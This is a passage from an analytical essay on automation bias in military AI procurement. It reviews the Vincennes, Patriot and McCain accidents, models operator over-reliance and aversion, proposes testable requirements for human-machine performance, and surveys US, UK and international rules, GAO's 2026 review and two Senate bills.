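Ding recounts another explanation for the report of a descent, from a 1992 thesis in which Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval officer, reconstructed the shootdown. Aegis had labelled the airliner as track 4474. It may then have automatically changed the airliner's number to 4131, which a nearby ship had entered, and given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner, and they received no alert that the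 number had changed.

On the official account, Aegis's output was right and the Vincennes crew acted against it, which is the reverse of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues describe the case as harm from a bias against the automation, but it is less certain that the crew distrusted the output. They may have misread the altitude or looked at another aircraft's, in which case they never took in the correct information and so could not have rejected it. If Dotterway is right, the crew did over-rely on Aegis in one small respect, by assuming that a track number would keep referring to the same aircraft.

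The formal investigation cleared Captain Rogers of blame, although other accounts criticise his aggressive pursuit of the gunboats. Relatives of some of the dead later sued. Ding counted more than 70 references to Rogers in the investigation's 153-page report and none to RCA. The absence of findings against buyers and developers is weak evidence that they did nothing wrong. Military operators usually staff these boards of inquiry and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials, so the boards tend not to examine how a system came to be designed.

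### The case against the buying process

Researchers usually explain accidents like these with one of two theories. Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents is that some systems are so complex, and trouble spreads through them so fast, that they will eventually fail in ways nobody predicted. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" respond that some groups, such as aircraft carrier crews, avoid disaster through experience and a habit of learning from mistakes. Ding objects that both theories consider a system only after it enters service, when the customer and developer have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. According to one study of military aviation mishaps, 70% to 90% of those decisions are made in the concept stage.

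Ding blames the "waterfall" method, in which a programme fixes its requirements at the start and then designs, builds, tests and fields the system in that order. Operators first use the product near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. As a result, awkward interfaces go unfixed, developers never learn how people will use the system, and the military fields it with hazards it already knows about. Hawley told Ding of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

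A Patriot failure in 1991 shows how developers can misjudge the way operators use a system. A Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's software lost precision in tracking missiles when it ran for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for that long. They could have checked this assumption without a theory of human psychology, by asking crews how long they left the system on. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond on the 737 MAX also proved wrong.

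Ding contrasts these accidents with one success. In August 2021 the US Air Force planned the evacuation of Kabul with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which builds products in short cycles with constant user feedback. When the number of flights overwhelmed the tool, developers worked with its users and fixed it within 12 hours.

These cases give good reason to think that purchasing contributed to the accidents, but they do not show how much. The waterfall method was the Pentagon's normal way of buying software, so most of the systems that never had a serious accident were bought this way too, as were the Patriot batteries that intercepted Iraq's missiles. Ding does not compare accident rates under the two methods. Kabul was a single operation, and Ding acknowledges that a planning error there would have had different consequences from a mistake with a weapon.

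By Ding's standard, the strongest evidence would be a hazard that people knew about in advance, that did not make the system more complex, and that training could not have fixed. The McCain's touch screens come closest. Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles was known, but the Army could at least have warned its operators. The Vincennes case relies heavily on one engineer's memory of an argument more than 40 years earlier. Another weakness, which Ding does not discuss, is that if the crew was looking at data from an aircraft landing on a carrier, Jaffe's indicator would have shown a descent and made them even surer that they were under attack.

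### The case for training, doctrine and stress

Kahn and colleagues explain two of the accidents by how each service chose to use its system. Patriot and Aegis can both identify targets and fire either automatically or under manual control. The Army ran Patriot in automatic mode by default and trained crews with what critics called rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track and taught them that parts of Aegis were prone to fail. That such similar systems were used so differently suggests that design alone does not determine how operators behave.

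The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on very few accidents. Kahn and colleagues show the Navy's sceptical attitude by quoting a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it may not describe what the Vincennes crew had learned. They present the Vincennes as proof that crews trained to doubt a machine can also make a terrible mistake, and they do not conclude that the Navy's approach is safer.

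Patriot's own history is better evidence for the importance of doctrine. The system had both modes from the start, but crews were told not to use automatic mode in 1984, and by 2002 the guidance had made it the default. The RAF inquiry also supports the importance of doctrine. Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk substantially, because they had so little time and information. But if a short delay would probably have led the software to reclassify the Tornado, an order to hold fire a little longer might have saved its crew without any change to the code. Such an order would also have put the battery in more danger whenever the missile was real.

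Better training seems to have had limited effects. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their exercises. Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Training times had not grown much, so these results don't show whether adequate training would work. But Hawley also thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right second, and that it is unreasonable in many respects to expect them to do this reliably. If that is correct, the customer bought a system whose safety depended on something operators cannot do reliably.

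Stress and fatigue contributed. The McCain's watchkeepers were acutely tired, and the fleet was short of staff. But a customer that buys a weapon for combat should expect its operators to be frightened and in a hurry. The psychologist Richard Pew told Congress after the Vincennes shootdown that designers decide what to automate when they first define a system's architecture, and that they needed better ways to account for human performance at that stage.

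The two explanations are also more compatible than they appear. Human systems integration covers training as well as screens and software, so a requirement can address all three. Hawley, whose evidence Ding uses throughout, blames the Army's trust in the machine, its inadequate training and the way it develops systems.

### Which failures could a requirement have prevented?

The McCain collision is the clearest case. A contract that enforced the existing standards would have kept the mechanical throttles, or at least required someone to justify removing them. A rule that no station could take over the steering by accident, in any mode, would have prevented the transfer that started the confusion, though neither requirement would have addressed the crew's lack of sleep.

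Better requirements could have addressed several of Patriot's faults. The Army could have limited how often the system labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, measured in realistic air traffic. It could also have asked for criteria that units could tighten to suit the enemy they faced, and for an option between firing only on command and firing unless stopped. If Hawley's version of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, a plain warning that a ready launcher would fire at once might have saved the pilot. But no requirement for Patriot could have prevented the fault in the Tornado's transponder or the late arrival of the battery's communications equipment in Kuwait.

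The Vincennes is the hardest case to be confident about. If Dotterway's reconstruction is correct, an alert for changed track numbers would have helped. Showing the altitude trend would have helped if it is not. A customer that consulted experienced operators might well have asked for both. Even with both, the ship would still have been in a gunfight, with a crew expecting an air attack.

Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years American rules had required systems like Patriot to operate under "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. Officials, developers and users all asserted that Patriot complied, even when the control amounted to little more than a person sitting at the console.

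## What would a requirement that covers the operator say?

A requirement for "positive human control" cannot be enforced, because no test could show that a system lacks it. A minimum accuracy for the machine is easy to test, but it does not limit the mistakes that the operator and machine make together.

### Why an accuracy figure is not enough

Weapons could perform worse in operators' hands than their designers intended long before AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, engineers designed the US Army's Stinger anti-aircraft missile to hit more than 60% of the time, but the original design would have hit only 30% when soldiers from combat units fired it.

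The earlier formula for the combined error, *e* × *r* + (1 − *e*) × *a*, adds the wrong labels that analysts accept to the right ones that they reject. It is exact if the vehicle-labelling software only has to sort each contact (an object it has picked out in the footage) into military or civilian, because an analyst who rejects the wrong label is left with the right one. If there are more labels, an analyst may reject a wrong label such as "tank" and choose another wrong one, so the true error is higher than the formula gives.

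A machine with a 5% error rate mislabels 50 of 1,000 contacts. If the over-reliance rate *r*, the share of those errors that analysts accept, is 18%, they accept 9. If the army then buys a better machine that mislabels only 20, but analysts come to trust it more and *r* rises to 50%, they accept 10. That is one more than before, even though the machine makes 60% fewer errors. The better machine reduces the number of accepted errors only if *r* stays below 45%, which is 18% multiplied by the ratio of the old error rate to the new one (5% to 2%).

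These figures are illustrative. Civilians in the aircraft test by Kahn and colleagues had a rate of about 18%, and the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* makes 50% plausible, but the jump from 18% to 50% is an assumption.

So far the analysts have rejected no right labels. Suppose they reject 2% of them (*a* = 2%) with either machine:

| Out of 1,000 contacts | First machine (*e* = 5%) | Better machine (*e* = 2%) |
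| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels from the machine | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong labels that analysts accept | 9 | 10 |
| Right labels that analysts reject | 19 | about 20 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 28 | about 30 |

The second term is now about twice the first. Right labels are so much more common than wrong ones that rejecting just over 1% of them causes as many errors as all the over-reliance. The analysts cut the first machine's errors from 50 to 28, but they make the better machine's results worse by correcting 10 errors and adding about 20. Both machines would pass a requirement for 95% accuracy.

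Two mathematical models suggest why *r* might rise as *e* falls. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model an employer who pays people to check an AI's answers. Checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so if the employer pays a fixed sum for each correct answer and the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the sum must be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. They prove that under any scheme based on accuracy alone, the payment needed grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) find that a more capable AI improves joint performance if people judge its ability correctly, but can reduce it over some range if they overestimate it. Neither model predicts a rate for soldiers, because they have reasons to check an AI's answers that paid workers lack.

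### Four requirements and how to test them

A drafter who cannot predict the over-reliance rate can still work out how much of it the army can tolerate. Suppose the army will accept 20 wrong decisions in 1,000 from a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, and expects analysts to reject up to 1% of right labels. Those rejections account for 9.5 of the 20. That leaves 10.5 for the machine's 50 errors, or a ceiling on *r* of 21%. Rounded down, the requirement might read:

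> Trained analysts who classify 40 contacts an hour for a four-hour shift shall accept no more than 20% of the software's wrong labels and reject no more than 1% of its right ones.

Testers verify this by having analysts from the units that will use the software review footage with known answers, at that pace and for that long, and counting both kinds of mistake. The requirement should state the pace because a developer could otherwise pass the test with rested analysts who take ten minutes over each contact. Wrong labels also have to be about as rare in the test as in service. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how people searching images miss more targets as targets become rarer. A test with too many wrong labels would therefore overstate the share that analysts catch in service. If 5% of labels are wrong, an analyst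 sees about eight wrong ones in a shift, so the test needs many shifts.

In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) advised US national security agencies to measure the human-machine team instead of the AI alone.

This kind of measurement can continue after delivery, as it does at airports. Many airports project images of fictional guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes, and record whether screeners notice. American screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues. An army could add old footage containing known labelling errors to an analyst's ordinary work, provided it had a safeguard to stop a planted label from reaching anyone with a weapon.

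A second requirement could cover what the software tells analysts about its own uncertainty:

> The software shall display with each label its estimated probability that the label is correct. Of the labels displayed at 90%, between 85% and 95% shall be correct.

Testers can check this without analysts by comparing the displayed probabilities with the results on agreed footage. Horvitz and colleagues recommend such displays, along with a warning when conditions differ greatly from those the system was trained on. But an accurate display may not lead to better decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 online workers answer difficult reasoning questions alone and then with advice from a language model. When wrong advice contradicted their own answer, people followed it 56% of the time. Highlighting the uncertain words in the advice cut this to 38%. It also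 seems to have reduced how often they followed good advice, from 66% to 52%, though that drop could be due to chance. A display requirement therefore cannot replace the ceiling.

The third makes analysts look before they confirm:

> The software shall hide its label until the analyst has entered a classification. If the two differ, a second analyst who has seen neither shall classify the contact before anyone acts on it.

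A simpler version would disable the confirm button until the image had been on screen for 30 seconds. Testers can verify either version by trying to bypass it and then checking the logs from the operator trial.

Reasonable evidence supports asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises experiments in which this and similar interruptions reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also describes an experiment in which three such measures failed with 373 people judging how likely psychiatric patients were to be violent. An independent first answer also can't help when the analyst and the software make the same mistake. The evidence for delays is mixed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses improved decisions when users' trust in the AI was high, but Becker and colleagues cite work in which a delay did not stop people from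 missing rare targets. They also cite conflicting results on whether a second searcher helps.

This requirement binds the customer as well as the developer. At the reported Iran campaign pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, checking each target for five minutes would take about 83 hours of analysts' time, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. A customer that writes a five-minute check into the requirement has to provide enough analysts or admit that it does not intend the checks to happen.

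The last of the four concerns evidence:

> For each decision, the system shall record the image, label and probability on the analyst's screen, the software version, any other material the analyst opened, the time taken and the answer given.

Testers can pick 50 decisions at random from the trial, ask someone who was absent to rebuild each screen from the record, and compare the results with a video. Without the record, the army cannot measure over-reliance in service, and investigators cannot tell whether an analyst had only one blurred image or ignored a clear second one. The record will not stop an analyst from accepting a wrong label.

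The requirement "a human shall remain in the loop" gives testers nothing to measure. An analyst who confirms 1,000 labels an hour without looking at the screen would meet it. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence software, describes meaningful human control as a requirement but "not yet a validated interface". It calls for tests of override and abort mechanisms with real operators on representative missions, but only in 2029 and 2030.

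### A fuller list from civilian procurement

These four requirements leave out training, updates and much else. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, offer a wider list for civilian authorities that buy AI. They argue that if a buyer does not specify how people and the system will interact, the supplier decides. They turn an ethical principle into a requirement on the interaction, then turn that requirement into a clause in the procurement documents. The clause can set a minimum that every bidder must meet, a criterion for comparing bids, or a condition for acceptance, such as a test in which representative users work through realistic scenarios.

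Their list has five dimensions. The clauses in the right-hand column are examples for the vehicle software:

| Dimension | What the buyer specifies | Possible clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and explainability | What the system must explain, to whom and when | Analysts can see which part of the image produced a label |
| Human oversight and control | Where a person must confirm, how to override or suspend the system, who handles unclear cases | Any analyst can switch off the labels with one action |
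| User competence and cognitive load | Training, certification, limits on mental effort under time pressure | No analyst receives more than 40 contacts an hour |
| Accountability and traceability | Logs, software versions, who did what, who can read the records | Investigators can rebuild the screen behind any decision |
| Adaptivity and behavioural predictability | How far the system may change, who approves updates, how users learn of them | No new version enters service until analysts have repeated the operator trial |

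Abbasi and colleagues built the list from existing literature on AI ethics, interaction design, requirements engineering and procurement. They have not tried it on a real purchase, and they leave validation to future work. The list is a useful guide to what a drafter might forget, but there is no evidence yet that following it leads to fewer wrong decisions. It also sets no limit on over-reliance. One of their examples requires that an operator can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision, but a system would meet this requirement even if its operator never overrode anything.

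An accident supports this kind of requirement more directly. *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications* (Cummings, 2023) discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was not paying attention. The designers had chosen not to alert the driver when the car's vision system struggled to identify something, and the car could not detect that its driver was distracted. Cummings holds that these two design choices led directly to the death and that nobody had identified these matters as important requirements. She wants drafters of requirements to consider 14 matters, including how time pressure affects decisions and whether operators could help detect an enemy's attempts to fool the AI without becoming overloaded.

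### Objections to specifying how operators behave

Soldiers find new uses for equipment, and commanders change the pace of work. An army might test the vehicle software on desert roads, then use it in a city at twice the speed, after the developer has replaced the model. A ceiling measured under the old conditions would then be of little use. Cummings proposes further tests with people whenever the software changes meaningfully, but adds that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful. A contract could define it, for example as any change to the analyst's screen, the planned pace of work or the kind of terrain. If the Pentagon holds to its 30-day deadline for adopting new models, full trials will be too slow, and planting errors during ordinary work may be the only check that is fast enough.

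Programme managers may also object that detailed requirements cause delay. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which deals with the European Union's AI Act, points out that a drafter could go on adding requirements endlessly, down to the maximum length of an overseer's shift. Ding's criticism of programmes that fix everything at the start partly supports this objection. The objection applies much more to the 30-second timer than to the ceiling, because the timer dictates a design before anyone has tried it, while the ceiling leaves the developer free to change the screen after each round of user tests. If a programme has room for only one of the four requirements, the ceiling is the one to keep. It still takes analysts' time, which a busy army may not want to give, but fast development doesn't by itself supply the evidence they would gather.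 Cummings observes that agile methods are supposed to involve users earlier, but in recent years have concentrated on speed and "good enough" releases.

Operators can come to do a forced check without thinking. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools said they checked less when they were short of time or thought little was at stake, and some approved commands without examining them. An analyst who has to enter an answer before seeing the software's label can learn to enter "civilian" every time and wait for the label.

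Planted errors are the best available reply. One interviewee became more careful after catching the AI citing an article that did not exist, and a customer can plant such errors deliberately. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. When the experimenters added 50 extra trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the rare ones in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed at about 2% or below. In a further experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones, so planted labels would have to resemble the software's own mistakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing errors that people have already caught. They also show that if an employer rewards people for catching planted errors, the incentive to check depends on how many errors the employer plants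 rather than on how often the AI fails. Becker's students searched for letters without AI advice, so the method still needs a trial with military analysts.

The most serious objection is that measures against over-reliance may make operators reject good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* found that most of the measures it tested reduced reliance in general without helping people to tell good advice from bad. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses for checking the AI improved the combined results of people and AI, but people completed fewer tasks and sometimes relied less on the AI even when it was clearly better. This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. When Bo and colleagues displayed a warning to verify the model's answers, people followed less of the wrong advice on the reasoning questions and no less of the good advice. The warning did not significantly improve their judgement of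 the advice when the task was to estimate the number of beans in a jar. In Skitka's flying experiment, an instruction to verify did not help.

By the formula, when a machine is wrong 5% of the time, cutting *r* by ten percentage points prevents 5 errors in 1,000, while raising *a* (aversion) by one point adds 9.5. With a machine that is wrong 2% of the time, the figures are 2 and 9.8. A safeguard that makes analysts slightly more suspicious of correct labels can therefore do more harm than good, and this risk grows as the machine improves, so the first sample requirement limits both rates.

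The comparison changes if some errors matter more than others. If the army regards accepting a wrong label as 20 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, a one-point cut in *r* is worth slightly more than a one-point rise in *a* with the 5% machine. But rejecting a correct "civilian" label can get a bus driver killed, as can accepting a false "military" one. A careful drafter would therefore set separate limits on how often civilian vehicles are mistaken for military ones and how often the reverse happens, whether the mistake began with the software or the analyst.

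## What do current rules demand, and do programmes comply?

American and British rules both require buyers of military AI to consider its operators, but mostly in general terms. A buyer can follow most of these rules without learning how many of a system's mistakes its operators accept.

The force of a rule depends on who made it and who can set it aside. Only a legislature can change a statute. A directive or instruction is an internal order that binds a ministry's staff until the ministry changes or waives it. A technical standard usually binds a developer only if the contract requires it. Advice binds nobody, although an investigator may ask why a programme ignored it. These differences have mattered more in the United States since January 2026, when the Pentagon set up a board that can waive non-statutory rules on testing and contracting.

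### American rules

Few of the American rules are set by statute. In 2008 Congress told the defense secretary to coordinate human systems integration across the department's purchases, but left the details to the department. Those details are now in Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, which requires programme managers to plan for operators' abilities, workload and training from early in a programme. An army that buys the vehicle-labelling software under this instruction has to consider its analysts, but does not have to state how many wrong labels they may accept.

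MIL-STD-1472, the Pentagon's human-engineering standard, gives more concrete design criteria for things like controls, displays and alarms, and testers can check many of them by inspecting the equipment. The touch screens on the USS John S. McCain show why such criteria are worth enforcing. But analysts can still confirm most of the software's errors even when the screen is easy to read.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because a missile-defence battery and a drone need different kinds of control. That makes the phrase as hard to test as Patriot's "positive human control". The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. The vehicle software does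 not fire weapons, so if the army buys it as an intelligence tool, the directive probably does not apply, even if commanders order strikes based on its labels.

In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, issued a memo with six tenets for what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. Under one tenet, programmes should build Responsible AI into all applicable AI requirements, including those that the armed services set jointly. Four years later Hegseth ordered the joint process abolished, which removed one way of applying the tenet. The memo was also weaker than an order. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes Alissa Czyz of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Czyz said the department had signalled that programmes should follow the memo, but that it was "not a department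 instruction".

Another of the tenets concerns "warfighter trust", and here the department was mainly concerned that operators would trust AI too little, a problem known as algorithm aversion. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the department's 2022 plan for carrying out the memo holds that Responsible AI overcomes "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speeds adoption. The plan also aims for "justified confidence", which would rule out trust that a system has not earned. But a programme that judged its success by how willingly operators used the software would not detect over-reliance.

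These documents seem to have survived the Pentagon's new AI strategy of January 2026, though they may soon be revised. The strategy required the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's adoption of AI, to bring existing AI policy into line with it, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). That suggests revision rather than repeal, and GAO was still measuring progress against the 2022 plan in October. Directive 3000.09 also appears to be in force, since Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the department's definitions, which would make little sense if it had already replaced them. The human systems integration instruction and MIL-STD-1472 are not AI policy, so the order to revise AI guidance does not clearly apply to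 them.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The January strategy was one of three memos issued on the same day. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as a wartime-speed agenda. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, opens the strategy with President Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI for the sake of prosperity and security. In June, Trump also directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026).

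Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, that "speed wins", and that delay is dangerous because America's adversaries are putting AI into their own forces. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech at SpaceX that month, he called it unacceptable that the department's staffing and committee work took months or years.

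This argument has some merit. If analysts can watch only a fraction of the drone footage, they will miss rocket launchers every month they go without the software, and soldiers may die as a result. Fast delivery can also expose a bad interface sooner, as Ding argues. But whether delay is riskier than error must depend on the system, since a mistaken forecast of spare parts does much less harm than a mistaken target.

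Short cycles also help with over-reliance only if someone counts the mistakes operators accept. Hegseth told commanders to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". Adoption rises whenever operators use a system more, whether or not they should trust it, so an analyst who confirmed every label without looking would score well on it. GAO reports that the strategy also calls for metrics of AI's effect on missions. These could reveal over-reliance if they counted wrong decisions separately, but an overall score could hide it, as the total did in Skitka's flying experiment.

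The strategy also changed the meaning of Responsible AI. According to GAO, the term now includes using models whose suppliers do not restrict lawful military uses, and the strategy makes a model's objectivity a primary criterion for buying it. Neither change helps people drafting requirements account for how operators will use a system.

### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026, after asking ten parts of the department about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the ten included all the main armed services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command. The projects' tasks included identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

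According to NPR, officials on four of the ten projects told GAO that their requirements did not align with the Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes reports the same answer as "no requirements matched the tenets", which suggests that the drafters left the subject out rather than wrote something contrary to it. On either reading, the four projects fell short on the part of the memo that most directly concerns requirements.

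Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and four said they had not. Any system that picks out targets carries some risk, so a team that has found none may not have looked yet. Seven officials said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other three did not know. Even this monitoring may not detect over-reliance, because checking the software's labels shows only how often the software is wrong, and an army also has to record what analysts did with the wrong labels.

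Ten projects are a very small sample. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Even in a random sample, a result of four in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO did not choose its ten at random, and it warns against generalising from them. Some of the projects were at an early stage, as Czyz told NPR, so their teams might still add what was missing. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

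The survey also covered much more than operators, because the tenets include governance, staffing and the whole life of a product. A project could fall short because of poor oversight and still limit over-reliance well, or meet every tenet on paper without limiting it at all. The four projects therefore don't show how many customers overlooked the operator.

The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes, before the January strategy existed. The strategy therefore cannot have caused the shortfalls that officials reported. They arose under the older policy, when the department's stated aim was to adopt AI both responsibly and quickly.

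GAO's findings about the offices above these projects do not depend on a sample. In 2023 the department authorised ten posts in the division that promotes Responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three and thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. If those three people divided the known uses of AI equally, each would have 126, though the 2022 plan leaves most of the practical work to the services and agencies. The plan divided that work into 64 tasks. In April 2026, nearly four years after the department issued the plan, 29 were unfinished.

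The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a generative AI toolkit. Four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had in those months. Air Force officials, for example, had difficulty getting other organisations' practices while building their own oversight system. Bot Mutiny reports that a Marine Corps respondent said the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified networks, and that an Air Force respondent complained that companies' proprietary models were opaque.

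These gaps affect who is to blame for an incomplete requirement. Officials told GAO that better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them apply AI responsibly. A drafter who had nobody to ask and could not open the tools at work has a better excuse than one who ignored good advice, and whoever left the posts empty shares the fault. The drafter is not fully excused, though, because the human systems integration instruction and decades of research on automation bias were available without the division's help.

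GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the staffing shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had also urged federal agencies to learn from past AI purchases.

### Two Senate bills

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) and the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), both U.S. Senate bills, would turn parts of this policy into statute, which the Pentagon could not waive. Their sponsors introduced them in June 2026, and the Senate referred both to its Armed Services Committee. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

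| | S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | S. 4697 (Schiff) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that recommends targets | Counts as "high-consequence" AI | Covered if it is part of a weapon system, with exceptions |
| Approval | A very senior official approves each high-consequence use in writing before deployment | Senior officials review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding |
| Accountable person | A named decision-maker, or chain of them, who knows how the system fails and can stop it in practice | A designated commander, however much the AI contributed |
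| Information for people who use the system | The basis for significant outputs, where technically feasible | Timely feedback on the system's status and the quality of its data |
| Records | Logs good enough for an investigation | Target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Tests of how operators respond | Not mentioned specifically | Optional |

Gillibrand's bill would require the defense secretary to revise the department's contracting rules within 180 days to carry out the act. Suppliers of the most advanced models would have to report certain incidents, within 72 hours for the theft of a model and within seven days for newly discovered dangerous behaviour. These reports concern the model and its security, so a supplier would not have to report that an analyst had confirmed a wrong label unless the secretary extended the list of reportable incidents.

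The bill's section on human judgment is more useful to a drafter. It would allow AI to support decisions about force but not to "substitute for accountable human judgment", and it would require the "practical ability" to override the system. An army could hardly claim that an analyst had this ability if the planned pace of work left only a few seconds for each target. The bill sets no minimum time or maximum error rate, so the department would have to supply them.

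Schiff's bill comes closer to imposing the missing requirement. It would make the CDAO write "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's ethical principles and help develop benchmarks, including some for how well people and machines perform together. Interfaces, training and doctrine would have to make operators analyse the system's output instead of just receiving it. But the bill makes testing operators optional. Tests "may include" how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation, while most of the other testing provisions use "shall". A programme short of time could therefore skip the test most likely to reveal over-reliance and still comply.

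The bill also exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets without further human involvement. They are exempt from the provisions on accountable commanders, interfaces, records and testable requirements, but not from those on testing. The wording is ambiguous, but a developer could argue that it fits the vehicle-labelling software, which finds and labels vehicles by itself and leaves the rest to analysts. People's tendency to accept software's mistakes does the most damage when the software leaves everything else to them.

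### British rules

The main British rule is the UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), an internal directive that all ministry staff must apply, from the first research on a system to its disposal. It lists requirements managers among the customers to whom it especially applies. It covers both object recognition in surveillance and decision-support tools, so if the British army bought the vehicle software, it could not avoid the directive by calling the software an intelligence tool.

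The ministry foresaw the problem, as the directive warns that generative AI can produce wrong but credible outputs that mislead operators into poor decisions. It also says that where AI advises an operator, the programme should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the AI may have. The programme should include that influence in its analysis of the system's risks.

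If the project team applied this to the vehicle software, it might find that analysts can open the raw footage and a second sensor's image, but rarely open either at 40 contacts an hour. The team would then record the software's influence as high. High influence need not mean over-reliance, though, and the team would still have to show analysts some wrong labels to find out how many they accept.

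Both provisions use "should", while the directive uses "must" for its firmer demands, including that confidence in a system must match the reliance that people place on it. This is close to a rule against automation bias, and a drafter could use it to set a limit on over-reliance. The ministry lets the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence is good enough, and it sets no scale for dependability. A programme that cannot meet some part of the directive may also adapt it, if it assesses and manages the extra risk. This flexibility is reasonable for a technology that changes so fast, but it makes a breach hard to prove.

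Evidence on whether British programmes comply comes mainly from the ministry itself. In October 2025 it published *Laying the Groundwork* (UK MoD, 2025), a report by its Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee the ethical use of AI in each part of defence. The ministry describes the report as a summary of findings from putting that system of officers into practice, and calls the work "the start of a journey". A ministry's account of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside audit like GAO's, which at least gives the number of projects that fell short.

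### International rules

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds states that have ratified the protocol, including Britain. The United States has not ratified it but reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

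This rule does not clearly cover decision-support software. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage may look more like a pair of binoculars than a weapon, and lawyers disagree about whether such software is a means or method of warfare when commanders use its output to choose targets. If a state decides that it is not, no review is required. States carry out these reviews themselves and have no general duty to publish them, so outsiders usually cannot tell what a state decided or why.

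A legal review, when one takes place, could cover over-reliance because it considers how the state expects to use the weapon. If analysts accept most of the software's wrong labels, the expected use includes attacks on some mislabelled vehicles. But the reviewing lawyer needs a figure for how often analysts accept wrong labels. If the customer didn't ask for that figure in the requirement, the lawyer is likely to see only the software's accuracy and a description of the human check, and may reasonably assume that the check works.

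The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI is not legally binding, but states that endorse it make a political commitment to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. This clause covers training but not procurement, and training of this kind only partly corrected the bias in Skitka's experiment.

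## Should the customer or the developer have written the requirement?

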